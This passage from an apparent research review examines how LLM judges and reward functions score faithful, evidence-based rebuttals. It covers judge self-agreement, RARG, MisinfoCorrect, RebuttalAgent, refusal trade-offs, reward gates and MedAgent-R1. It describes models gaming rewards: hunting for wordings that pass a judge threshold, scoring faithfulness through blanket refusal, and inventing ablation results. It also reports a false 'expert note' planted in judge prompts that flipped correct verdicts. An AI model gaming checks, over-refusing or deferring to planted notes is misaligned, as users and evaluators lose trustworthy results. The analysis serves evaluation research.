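The judges probably disagree because the model running Kang and colleagues' system has already checked each fact against the passages and discarded those it found unsupported. When the same model judges the remaining facts, it is likely to repeat its earlier mistakes. Any system that uses one model both to filter outputs and to measure the result has this problem. Qwen can't simply be the stricter judge, because it judged the results more leniently than DeepSeek did when Qwen ran the system. Preference for its own writing isn't a good explanation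 either, because Qwen showed no such leniency towards facts it had written under a different method, which accepts every fact without checking it. Without human labels, there is no way to tell whether 14% or 34% is closer to the truth.

### Reported errors counted as hallucinations

A judge can also read the text accurately but answer the wrong question. In June 2026, Rodrigues published a study of teams of three AI agents planning a trip, in which one agent had been given the wrong destination. The error appeared to spread when all the agents could read each other's messages, because a judge found more hallucinations in their outputs. Rodrigues later withdrew that conclusion.

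The judge's instructions in a later, unpublished run were to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" had noticed the error, but the sentence mentions Lisbon, so the judge could flag it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, had three judges from different vendors re-score 1,832 saved outputs from that run. For each of six facts, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own or only attributed it to another source. The rate of mentions is the sum of the two, so the effect of sharing messages divides in the same way:

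| Wrong values | Change when agents share all messages |
|---|---|
| Asserted | −2.1 percentage points |
| Attributed to another source | +22.0 percentage points |
| Mentioned in either way | +20.0 percentage points |

The small fall in asserted errors could be due to chance. Of 50 outputs by teammates who saw the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and one gave the right destination. But only 10 trials used full sharing, and no person has checked the labels. In later trials, asserted errors rose by 1.6 points when errors flagged by either of two judges were counted. Still, most of the original effect came from agents reporting the error rather than asserting it.

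A rebuttal has to mention the false claim it refutes, so the same instruction would lead a judge to penalize good rebuttals even if the judge compared them only with the evidence. The prompt needs to tell the judge to assess the claims a response asserts, not those it only mentions.

### A misleading note

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could gather evidence by running code, querying databases and inspecting files instead of relying on memory. The judges mainly assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers ran each judge three times and recorded the majority verdict. They then added a note to the prompt claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times.

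The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but then failed the agent. Brown and colleagues had another model compare the runs with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classified 67% to 75% of the harmful changes as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The other judges more often stopped too early or invented support for the note.

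Telling the judge in a note that there was an error had a much larger effect than asking it to check for one, and an expert's opinion had more effect than another model's. The judges deferred even when they had decisive evidence of their own. Deferring to an expert isn't always irrational, since a judge has no way to tell that the note is false and the expert might have noticed something the judge missed.

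Few of these tasks involve comparing a text with a document, but the result is relevant because judging prompts may include an earlier verdict or a reviewer's comment. Leaving these out is an easy precaution.

### The regress argument

When a language model judges whether a document supports a claim, its verdict is also a statement about a source and should be based on that source. The model can produce the verdict by reading the document or by recalling whether the claim is true. If we don't trust one model to write faithfully from a document, it is unclear why we should trust another to report faithfully what the document supports. We would need a second judge to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

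The swapped-reference results show that the worry is justified. We can still use a judge's scores if we know how often it makes mistakes, and we can estimate that without checking every verdict. But the estimate can't come only from more judges with the same weakness.

#### Is checking easier than writing?

One reply is that judging is easier than writing. A judge receives a finished claim, needs to find only the relevant passage, and returns a label instead of a text, so a weaker model might be able to check a stronger one. The success of FaithLens, a classifier with only 8 billion parameters, offers some support for this.

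The tests by Cheng and colleagues suggest the opposite. According to the human labels, 79% of the responses were grounded, while the two judges were right about 76% and 72% of them, so the judges made mistakes more often than the writers did. The comparison is imperfect because a writer can leave out anything it is unsure of, whereas a judge has to assess whatever the writer included, but this is also a reason to expect judging to be hard. A judge can confirm a claim from a single passage, but has to consider the whole document to establish that nothing in it supports the claim. Checking a single supported sentence may well be easier than writing a summary, but certifying that a long response contains no unsupported claims doesn't seem to be.

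Models can rely on memory even when a task is easy. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested only had to compare an answer with a reference, which is far easier than writing from a document, yet several failed about half the time.

### Beliefs that the writer and judge share

A judge model can miss an error if it has learned the same false claim as the model that wrote the text. Suppose a trial report shows that a popular supplement does not prevent colds, but two models have learned from many web pages that it does. One summarises the report and writes that the supplement prevents colds. The other judges the summary and passes it because the claim matches what it learned. It might have rejected a correct summary for the same reason.

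Adding another judge helps little if it shares the writer's belief. Suppose, as an invented example, that a writer makes 100 unsupported claims, 50 of which come from a belief the judges share. Each judge misses 45 of those 50 claims and 10 of the other 50.

| | From the shared belief | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by one judge | 45 | 10 |
| Missed by both judges | about 41 | 2 |

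The second judge removes most of the remaining ordinary errors but hardly any of those caused by the shared belief. The two judges would also agree on most of these claims, and a researcher could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

Ordinary benchmarks may contain few such cases, since most documents agree with what models have learned. A judge could therefore do well on a benchmark and still fail on a document that corrects a popular misconception, the kind of source a rebuttal needs.

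### Remedies

Using judges from different developers is a sensible defence against self-preference. FACTS Grounding averages scores from Google's and OpenAI's judges for this reason, although both companies have models on the leaderboard. If one of two judges scores its developer's model 3 points too high, the average rises by 1.5 points, too little to explain the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But different developers train on much of the same web, so their models learn many of the same claims. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT, Llama and Qwen judges all lost accuracy on the same science questions.

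Researchers can test for shared beliefs more directly by planting errors, as Ramprasad and Wallace did with their altered documents. They know the right verdict in advance, so they don't need another judge. But the test covers only the errors they think to plant, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Planted errors can also improve a judge through training. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, had a language model rewrite each training response so that its correct label flipped, with as few other changes as possible. A second model checked the result. They then trained Qwen3 8B both to label single responses and to pick the better response from each pair of original and rewrite. It reached a macro F1 of 99.6 on hallucination detection, compared with 94.9 without the pairs. GPT 5.6 and Gemini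 3.6 Flash scored 87.5 and 91.0 with no training on the task. The test items came from the same dataset as the training items, so the small judge may have learned patterns specific to that dataset, and its score on other text could be much lower. The model that checks the pairs could also make the same factual errors as the judge, and these could go unnoticed unless people inspect some of the pairs.

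Human labels are the best way to avoid an endless chain of models checking other models. People make mistakes too, but they can point to the passage they relied on, and their mistakes are less likely to match the models'. The labeled sample has to include enough unsupported text to measure how often the judge misses it. In Cheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5 missed 22 of the 68 ungrounded responses, or 32%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A random sample would also contain few documents that contradict a common belief, so researchers need to seek these out and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

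## Rewards for rebuttals that use evidence

Developers have used scores from automatic judges to train models that write rebuttals, despite the judges' weaknesses. So far, this training has done more to make replies sound like good rebuttals than to make them depend on evidence.

### What a good rebuttal needs

Suppose someone posts that COVID-19 vaccines change people's DNA, and a search finds a passage explaining that the vaccine's RNA never enters the cell nucleus, which holds the DNA. Each of these replies fails for a different reason:

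| Reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| Vaccines don't contain microchips. | It answers a different claim. |
| The vaccine's RNA stays outside the cell nucleus. | It doesn't openly refute the claim. |
| That's not right. The vaccine does nothing to your DNA. | It gives no evidence. |
| Only a fool would believe that. The RNA never enters the nucleus. | It is rude. |

A faithfulness judge would probably accept the rude reply, because the passage supports its only factual claim. A reward for rebuttals therefore has to score several qualities.

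People often write replies with these faults. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) analyzes 754 replies that Twitter users wrote in response to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. About 76% gave no evidence, 38% were rude, and 22% didn't explicitly refute the claim. One user wrote "You are born to speak nothing but lies" in reply to a post that called the vaccine gene therapy.

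### MisinfoCorrect

He and colleagues also had 17 students write 591 better replies. They used both sets to train MisinfoCorrect, a small model built on GPT-2, and then improved it through reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = α · politeness + β · refutation + γ · evidence + θ · fluency + λ · coherence

The Greek letters are weights. Fluency measures the probability GPT-2 assigns to the reply, and coherence measures how similar the reply is to the post. Politeness, refutation and evidence each come from a separate classifier built on BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for labelling text.

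Training with one of these three rewards at a time shows why the model needs all of them:

| Rewards used | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 |
| Politeness only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 |
| Refutation only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 |
| Evidence only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| All five | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 |

Rewarding only politeness made the model refute less, presumably because the easiest way to be polite is not to disagree. Rewarding only refutation made it ruder. Both approaches also lowered the evidence score.

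However, the evidence classifier uses only the post and the reply to estimate whether the reply contains sentences that back up the refutation. It has no source to check those sentences against, so a reply with an invented statistic could earn the full reward. MisinfoCorrect has no retrieved passages either, so any evidence it offers comes from its parametric knowledge.

The classifier may not have learned to recognise evidence. Its 573 negative examples were all tweets, while its 573 positive examples apparently consisted of 181 tweets that gave evidence and 392 replies by students. A classifier that learned only to tell students' writing from tweets would label 965 of the 1,146 examples correctly, or 84%. This would be the same kind of shortcut that Ramprasad and Wallace found in faithfulness classifiers.

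He and colleagues evaluated the finished model with the classifiers that had trained it, a method they warn can be faulty. They also asked people to compare replies, with two raters for each pair. In the 46 cases where the raters agreed, they preferred MisinfoCorrect's reply to a real one 76% of the time. Against a model trained on the same data without rewards, MisinfoCorrect won 15 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage over real replies may therefore come more from the students' examples than from the rewards.

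### How RARG finds evidence and learns to reply

Unlike MisinfoCorrect, Yue and colleagues' system RARG gives its generator source text, which it finds by searching COVID-19 research. Word matching selects 20 abstracts, a neural retriever ranks them, and the generator receives the best three or five.

The retriever computes a score f(a, b) for how relevant two texts are to each other. Yue and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 claims, each paired with the abstract that people had identified as the right evidence. For each claim x with evidence e, they also sampled four abstracts that word matching ranks high and four that it ranks low. One part of the training penalty is

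max(0, h − f(x, e) + τ)

where h is the highest score among the four high-ranked abstracts. The penalty disappears only when the right evidence beats all four by at least the margin τ. The other part pushes the right evidence above the low-ranked abstracts.

In a test on 229 claims, the retriever ranked the right abstract first 51% of the time, compared with 29% for word matching alone. It ranked the right abstract in the top five 75% of the time. The test collection had only about 5,600 documents. Finding one particular abstract among the 1.1 million in the full database is presumably harder, but the larger database may also contain other abstracts that would do just as well.

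The generator is Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Yue and colleagues first trained it to reproduce 568 replies from the MisinfoCorrect data, with the retrieved abstracts placed before each claim. The people who wrote those replies had never seen the abstracts, so the replies' wording depends on the claim and hardly at all on the abstracts. This stage could therefore teach the model to ignore its evidence.

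### RARG's reward

Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward for a reply y to a claim x:

r = refutation + factuality + politeness + α · [f(x, y) + max f(eᵢ, y)]

BERT classifiers supply the first three scores. The retriever supplies the other two, which are the reply's similarity to the claim and its similarity to the retrieved abstract eᵢ it matches best. The number α sets how much the similarities count.

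For example, the reply to the claim about DNA might be "This is not correct. The vaccine's RNA never enters the cell nucleus." Suppose α is 0.5 and the scores, which are invented, are as follows:

| Part of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Refutation | 0.95 |
| Factuality | 0.90 |
| Politeness | 0.98 |
| Similarity to the claim | 0.80 |
| Similarity to the three abstracts | 0.66, 0.72, 0.61 |

Only the best match among the abstracts counts, so the reward is

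r = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.98 + 0.5 × (0.80 + 0.72) = 3.59

Suppose the model wrote a generic reply that took nothing from the abstracts, and its best match fell from 0.72 to 0.69. If the other scores stayed the same, it would lose only 0.015 points. It could recover more than that by raising its refutation score from 0.95 to 0.97.

The training algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had after supervised training. The penalty keeps the model from producing odd text that scores well, but it also preserves habits from that training, including any tendency to ignore the abstracts.

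In the published formula, all three classifiers take the retrieved abstracts as input. But Yue and colleagues describe each training example as a claim, a reply and a yes-or-no label, with no abstract. A factuality classifier trained on such examples can't have learned to compare a reply with its evidence.

### How much the evidence changed RARG's replies

These are the average scores on 134 test claims about vaccines, from the same source as the training data:

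| Model | Refutation | Factuality | Similarity to claim | Similarity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without abstracts | 0.727 | 0.950 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
| Llama 2 with abstracts | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.776 | 0.694 |
| RARG after supervised training | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.702 |
| RARG after reinforcement learning | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.812 | 0.704 |

Without seeing the abstracts used as evidence, Llama 2 scored 0.674 for similarity to them, about 96% of RARG's final score. Giving it the abstracts raised the score by 0.020. This comparison is the best sign of evidence use in the study, because only the abstracts changed. Supervised training then added 0.008 and reinforcement learning 0.002. Yue and colleagues did not test the trained RARG without abstracts, so it is unclear whether it depends on them more or less than Llama 2 did.

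Reinforcement learning mainly improved scores other than similarity to the evidence. With α set to 1, the average reward rose by 0.077 during this stage. Refutation contributed more than half of that increase, and similarity to the evidence contributed 0.002, or less than 3%.

Even the rise of 0.002 is hard to interpret. The retriever that supplied this part of the reward also supplied the test score, and the BERT classifiers did the same for their parts. A model trained to raise a score will nearly always do better on that score, whether or not its replies are better. Yue and colleagues did not have people rate the replies, which they list as a limitation.

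### High factuality scores for irrelevant replies

Yue and colleagues also tested the models on Constraint, a dataset of claims about COVID-19 in general. The comparison includes BART, a much older and smaller model than Llama 2.

| Model | Refutation | Factuality | Similarity to claim | Similarity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.692 | 0.608 |
| MisinfoCorrect | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
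| Llama 2 without abstracts | 0.595 | 0.929 | 0.745 | 0.628 |
| Llama 2 with abstracts | 0.708 | 0.930 | 0.750 | 0.634 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.855 | 0.933 | 0.795 | 0.684 |
| RARG | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.805 | 0.682 |

BART has the highest factuality score, and MisinfoCorrect also scores higher than RARG. But Yue and colleagues found that the older models had overfitted and often wrote replies that closely resembled their training data. When a claim concerned a warning label on a box of masks, MisinfoCorrect's reply began "The vaccine is not a vaccine." MisinfoCorrect still averages 0.955 for factuality, so the classifier is probably responding to a correction's confident tone rather than its truth.

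Some of the scores on the vaccine claims aren't comparable with each other, either. Yue and colleagues report the same three scores for DialoGPT, another older model, as the MisinfoCorrect paper does, but with "evidence" renamed "factuality". They apparently copied these scores but rescored MisinfoCorrect, which went from 0.723 for evidence to 0.914 for factuality. Its lead over DialoGPT grew from 0.03 to 0.22, and most of that increase presumably comes from the change of classifier.

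GPT-3.5's replies were slightly more similar to the evidence than RARG's, which is a problem for RARG because GPT-3.5 may have written its replies from memory. Llama 2 is the only comparison model that Yue and colleagues describe as receiving RARG's abstracts.

Refutation scores can also mislead when the claim is true. One post in Constraint mentions that studies are linking air pollution to COVID-19 death rates, and criticises the Trump administration for relaxing environmental rules. RARG generated the reply, "The air pollution has nothing to do with the mortality rate." Several studies had reported such a link by late 2020. GPT-3.5's response called the claim valid and mentioned the studies, and Yue and colleagues count that response as an error. A model rewarded for refutation regardless of the evidence learns to contradict any claim it is given.

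### What similarity can and can't show

The reply about air pollution also shows why similarity is a poor measure of support. An abstract reporting that polluted areas had more deaths from COVID-19 would contradict the reply, but a retriever would probably rate the two texts as closely related because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

RARG's retriever is especially unsuited to telling support from contradiction. It is meant to match false claims with evidence against them, so it has to give high scores to pairs of texts that disagree. When it then scores a reply against an abstract, a high score means that the two concern the same question, but they may give different answers.

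The score for similarity to the evidence also adds little information beyond the score for similarity to the claim. On Constraint, the two scores rank the six models in the table in the same order, except that GPT-3.5 and RARG swap places. This is expected because the retriever selects abstracts for their relevance to the claim, so any reply that stays on the subject will resemble them. A reply that repeated the false claim would do well on both scores, and only the refutation classifier would penalise it.

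A low similarity score is more informative, because a reply that resembles none of the retrieved abstracts probably doesn't report their findings. MisinfoCorrect's low scores on Constraint are consistent with this, since it often wrote about vaccines when the claim was about something else.

A developer could measure support by replacing the similarity score with an entailment classifier that compares each factual claim in the reply with the abstracts. The classifier would catch the reply about air pollution if the search had found one of the studies, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the abstracts.

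### Testing use by swapping the evidence

A test of use could compare replies to the same claim based on different evidence. Suppose the claim is that the vaccine causes infertility. Passage e₁ reports pregnancy rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated women having fertility treatment, and passage e₂ reports how long vaccinated and unvaccinated couples took to conceive. Both are accurate and both count against the claim. The model writes reply y₁ from e₁ and reply y₂ from e₂, and the retriever compares each reply with both passages. These scores are invented:

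| | Passage e₁ | Passage e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reply y₁, written from e₁ | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reply y₂, written from e₂ | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The effect of the evidence is how much more each reply resembles its own passage than the other reply does:

D = ½ × [f(e₁, y₁) + f(e₂, y₂) − f(e₁, y₂) − f(e₂, y₁)]

Here D = ½ × (0.74 + 0.73 − 0.68 − 0.69) = 0.05. A model that ignored the passages would write the same kind of reply in both cases, so D would average zero over many claims, however closely the replies matched the subject. Subtracting the off-diagonal scores removes the similarity that comes from the subject alone, which RARG's metric leaves in.

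Unlike most of the replacement tests described earlier, this one uses only true passages, which makes it closer to normal use. But D can be high even if the model misreports both passages, for instance by reversing the results, so the replies would also need to be checked for support.

A different test would be to swap in evidence that supports the claim. If the passages show that the claim is true, a good system should stop refuting it. A system that still wrote "This is not correct" would not be basing its answer on the passages it cited. RARG's answer about air pollution suggests that it might fail this test, though one example doesn't prove it.

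### RebuttalAgent

In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) train a model called RebuttalAgent to write a different kind of rebuttal, the reply researchers send to reviewers who criticize their conference submission. The model receives a review, one comment from it and the most relevant paragraphs of the submitted paper. It writes an analysis of the reviewer's attitude and concerns, then a strategy, then the reply. The submitted paper is the source, and the reviewer's criticism may well be correct.

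The starting model is Qwen3-8B. He, Lyu and Fung first trained it on about 70,000 examples by larger models such as GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 0.1 · format + 0.3 · reasoning + 0.3 · response + 0.3 · diversity

A program checks the format. A copy of the model from the end of supervised training gives the other scores, so it grades replies from later versions of itself. The reasoning score covers the analysis and the strategy, and the diversity score penalises stock phrases and rigid lists. The response score covers persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence. If the grader weighs these three equally, evidence accounts for about a tenth of the total reward.

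A model that grades itself doesn't need a separate judge, but it is likely to repeat its own mistakes when grading, which is also a weakness of Kang and colleagues' system.

He, Lyu and Fung trained another copy of Qwen3-8B, called Rebuttal-RM, for evaluation, mainly using scores from people and from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also used other judges. The table compares RebuttalAgent with OpenAI's o3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

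| Judge | RebuttalAgent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal-RM | 9.42 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.27 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5 | 7.83 | 8.64 |
| Three human raters, 100 comments | 9.57 | 9.26 |

GPT-5 is the only judge that preferred o3. It differed most from Rebuttal-RM on persuasiveness, which covers the strength of the argument and its evidence. GPT-5 rated o3 about 1.5 points higher than RebuttalAgent, while Rebuttal-RM rated them nearly equal. GPT-5 may favour o3 because OpenAI made both. But GPT-4.1 is also from OpenAI and preferred RebuttalAgent, perhaps because GPT-4.1 generated some of RebuttalAgent's training examples.

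The human ratings are the best evidence for RebuttalAgent. The raters had experience as reviewers, didn't know which system had written each reply, and agreed well with each other. But they scored attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, and none of these directly measures whether the paper supports what the reply says. A reply scores higher on constructiveness if it describes specific revisions, and a model can describe revisions that nobody has made.

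He, Lyu and Fung removed from the training data any comments that called for new experiments, so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results. Even so, they praise one rebuttal for reporting additional ablation studies, which test a system by removing or changing one part at a time. A model that only writes text can't run experiments, so unless the paper already contained those studies, the model made them up. A judge of persuasiveness would then have given it credit for them.

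### Do readers prefer evidence?

Research on counter-arguments gives little reason to expect that readers clearly prefer replies that use evidence, so developers may not be able to rely on human ratings to reward such replies.

*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and other models of that time rebut opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Every model received retrieved evidence and instructions to write in one of three styles. The "justification" style emphasised facts and references, the "reciprocity" style asked the reader questions, and the plain style only required the models to use the evidence and be convincing. About 10% of the replies from Google's PaLM 2 argued for the opinion they were supposed to oppose, which is another reason to score refutation separately.

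A total of 1,879 people then ranked replies by persuasiveness. These are the mean ranks for two of the styles, and lower is better:

| Writer | Reciprocity | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.93 | 2.56 |

According to the paper's abstract, people preferred reciprocal replies over evidence-based ones. The reported means show the opposite, slightly for replies written by humans and more clearly for those written by GPT-3.5. Either the abstract or the means must be wrong, so we can't tell from this study which style readers prefer.

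It also compares styles rather than use of evidence. In one example, the post proposes that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. The retrieved evidence includes the share of parents who get exemptions and the fear that unvaccinated children will spread disease. GPT-3.5's reply in the justification style opens with an appeal to personal freedom and uses neither in the part that Verma and colleagues print. This isn't surprising, since the fear of disease supports the post more than the reply.

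Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of evidence itself. They had two models, Command R+ and the much smaller Mistral 7B, write three-sentence counter-arguments with and without web search results. Human raters ranked both models' replies higher overall when the models had search results. The raters ranked human-written replies last, the opposite of what Verma and colleagues found. This may be because Yeginbergen and colleagues had shortened the human-written replies to three sentences.

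The benefit did not extend to every score. Command R+ without search results was among the highest-rated for factuality. On sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, raters often preferred its general replies to ones built on specific facts.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also estimated how often the models used the search results, counting a reply if any of its sentences was at least 70% similar to any sentence in the results. By this measure, Command R+ used the results in 82% of its replies and Mistral in 51%. But the search results averaged about 5,500 words, or perhaps 250 sentences, so each reply had around 750 sentence pairs that could reach the threshold. Some replies written from memory would surely reach it too. The study had such replies from the same models, and scoring them would have shown how much of the 82% came merely from sharing a subject with the search results.

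The raters' preference for general replies is understandable. A reader who hasn't seen the source may doubt a specific figure, because they can't tell whether the reply reports it correctly. A vague statement that agrees with what the reader already believes feels safer. Human ratings can reward the correct use of evidence only if the raters read the evidence too.

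## Combining faithfulness with other goals

If developers rewarded only faithfulness, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question with "I can't tell from this document," since that answer never makes an unsupported claim. A rebuttal system that did this would leave false claims unanswered. Developers therefore combine faithfulness with other scores, and how they do so affects what the model learns.

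### Refusals that look faithful

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured what happens when a prompt forbids invention. They inserted made-up facts into long stretches of Balzac's fiction and gave four models quizzes of 30 questions. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some asked about things the text didn't mention. Each model took every quiz twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told it to answer "Not mentioned" where appropriate and ended with "Don't make it up." These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

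| | Ordinary prompt | "Don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, all text lengths | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Stated facts found, all text lengths | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| Faithfulness, longest texts | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Stated facts found, longest texts | 89.0% | 72.0% |

In the longest texts, the model missed 28% of the stated facts instead of 11%. Anyone who looked only at faithfulness would have seen a large improvement. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model could score 100% on faithfulness by refusing every question.

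The trade-off isn't inevitable. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than a point on stated facts. The prompt made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. The ordinary prompt didn't list "Not mentioned" as a possible answer, so some of the gains may come from allowing models to decline rather than from the warning.

A benchmark can penalize blanket refusal by testing each question twice. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs a passage that answers the question with a nearly identical one that lacks the key information. Under its strict measure, a model passes only if it answers correctly from the complete passage and declines with the incomplete one, so a model that always declines or always answers scores zero. Of the 39 models tested, 35 were much more prone to answering without enough information than to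 declining unnecessarily.

They also trained models with a reward that penalises both mistakes:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Incomplete | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The results depended heavily on the mix of complete and incomplete passages in the training data. Training only on incomplete passages reduced strict accuracy to zero, and training only on complete ones taught two Llama models to answer all the unanswerable questions. An even mix worked best, but only if both kinds came from the same datasets. When the complete passages came from one dataset and the incomplete ones from another, Llama 3.1 8B apparently learned to recognise the dataset. It answered 63% of the unanswerable questions in the style of the first dataset and declined 62% of the answerable ones in the style of the second.

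With matched pairs, the same model's strict accuracy rose from 45% to 76% on questions from ConFiQA, which Zhang and colleagues had not used for training. This shows that the passage influenced whether the model answered, but the answer could have come from memory. A model can't get the correct answer from memory when the passage changes the facts, and on ConFiQA passages with altered facts, strict accuracy rose only from 19% to 42%.

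### Sums, minima and gates

RARG and MisinfoCorrect add up their scores, weighting some of them. A developer could instead use the lowest score as the reward, or apply a gate that gives no reward unless faithfulness passes a threshold.

Suppose a model writes three replies to a false claim. Reply A refutes it forcefully and politely but invents its evidence. Reply B is less forceful and less polite but mostly reports what the source passage contains. Reply C politely declines to comment. The scores for these replies are hypothetical.

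| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Politeness | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Sum** | **2.13** | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| **Sum with faithfulness doubled** | 2.33 | 2.90 | **3.00** |
| **Minimum** | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.00 |
| **Sum with a gate at 0.5** | 0 | **2.10** | 2.00 |

The plain sum gives the highest score to the reply with invented evidence. Doubling the weight on faithfulness fixes that, but then the refusal scores highest. Reply B scores highest only if the weight is between 1.05 and 1.5, and other replies would give a different range. The underlying problem is that in a sum, large enough gains elsewhere can make up for any loss of faithfulness.

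The minimum doesn't allow this, but it depends only on the lowest score. Making reply B more polite wouldn't raise its combined score, because its refutation score would still be 0.60. The scores also need comparable scales. If a politeness classifier rarely gives less than 0.9 and a faithfulness judge rarely gives more than 0.8, politeness will almost never affect the minimum.

A gate rejects reply A outright and, among replies that pass, still rewards improvements in every score. But reply C also passes, and its reward is close to reply B's. A faithfulness gate therefore needs a second check that rejects empty replies, much like the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding.

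Gates also make rewards sparse. Many developers train with GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of replies to each request and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If one reply in ten passes the gate, a group of eight will contain no passing reply about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Every reply in such a group gets zero, so the model learns nothing from that request. A model that starts out mostly unfaithful may hardly learn, which is a good reason to begin with supervised training on faithful examples.

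The other drawback is that the reward depends heavily on one judge near the threshold. If reply B's faithfulness score fell to 0.49, its reward would drop from 2.10 to zero, while at 0.51 it would be 1.81. A trivial rewording could easily move a judge's score that far, so the model has a strong incentive to learn which wordings push this judge's score over the threshold.

### MedAgent-R1

A model that runs its own searches has more ways to earn a reward without doing the intended work. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) argue in *MedAgent-R1* that such a model controls both what evidence it gathers and how it uses that evidence, so it can exploit a reward that covers only one of these. For instance, it could run many searches and cite several results for every claim, in case one supports it.

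Their agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answers medical exam questions. It searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes a summary with numbered citations and a final answer. In words, the reward is

R = accuracy × gate + 0.5 · faithfulness + 0.2 · relevance − 0.1 · searches

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each claim in the summary, an entailment classifier scores every search result the claim cites, and the claim's score is the highest of these. If all the claims score above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average claim score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5. Relevance is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and the last term is the number of searches as a fraction of the limit of eight.

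Suppose the agent answers correctly but its three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The gate closes, and the accuracy and faithfulness terms together come to −0.25. Without the third claim, they would come to 1 + 0.5 × 0.925, or about 1.46. A wrong answer with only the two good claims would earn about 0.46, which is more than the correct answer earns with the poorly supported third claim included.

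| Training | Accuracy | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward without the gate or the faithfulness term | 74.8% | 28.5% |

Rewarding an agent only for correct answers nearly doubled the rate of bad claims. In one case, the agent trained this way recommended a suitable diabetes drug and wrote from memory that it cut major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial, the drug cut those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The agent still got full reward because its recommendation was right. Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable effect of rewarding correct answers on citations, but they counted only citations that moved to an altered passage.

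The faithfulness term accounts for the fall from 28.5% to 12.8%, and the gate accounts for the smaller drop that remains. Chen and colleagues report no run with a larger weight and no gate, so their results don't show whether a gate works better than a heavier weight. Their version without the gate also isn't a plain sum, since one bad claim still turns the faithfulness term negative. When they kept the gate and raised the weight from 0.5 to 1, the agent began to hedge and accuracy fell by about a point.

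An agent could also pass the gate by claiming very little. To check for this, physicians listed the claims that a good summary of the evidence should contain. The overlap between these lists and the agent's claims was 58.7 out of 100 after training on correct answers alone and 82.6 after training with the full reward, so the agent had not simply learned to claim very little.

#### Independent judges and physicians

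The evaluation did not use the classifier that supplied the reward. GPT-5.5 produced the rates in the table, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar ones, 32.5% for the agent rewarded only for correct answers and 5.2% for the full system. Physicians who didn't know which system had written each response also rated the full system's use of evidence higher, at 4.32 out of 5 compared with 2.87.

Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and found that 29.9% were unsupported for the agent rewarded only for correct answers, compared with 5.2% for the full system. Both rates are close to the automatic ones in the table, but they should have been well above them, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had judged unsupported. The physicians' labels support the direction of the result but perhaps not its exact size.

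#### Did the agent use its evidence?

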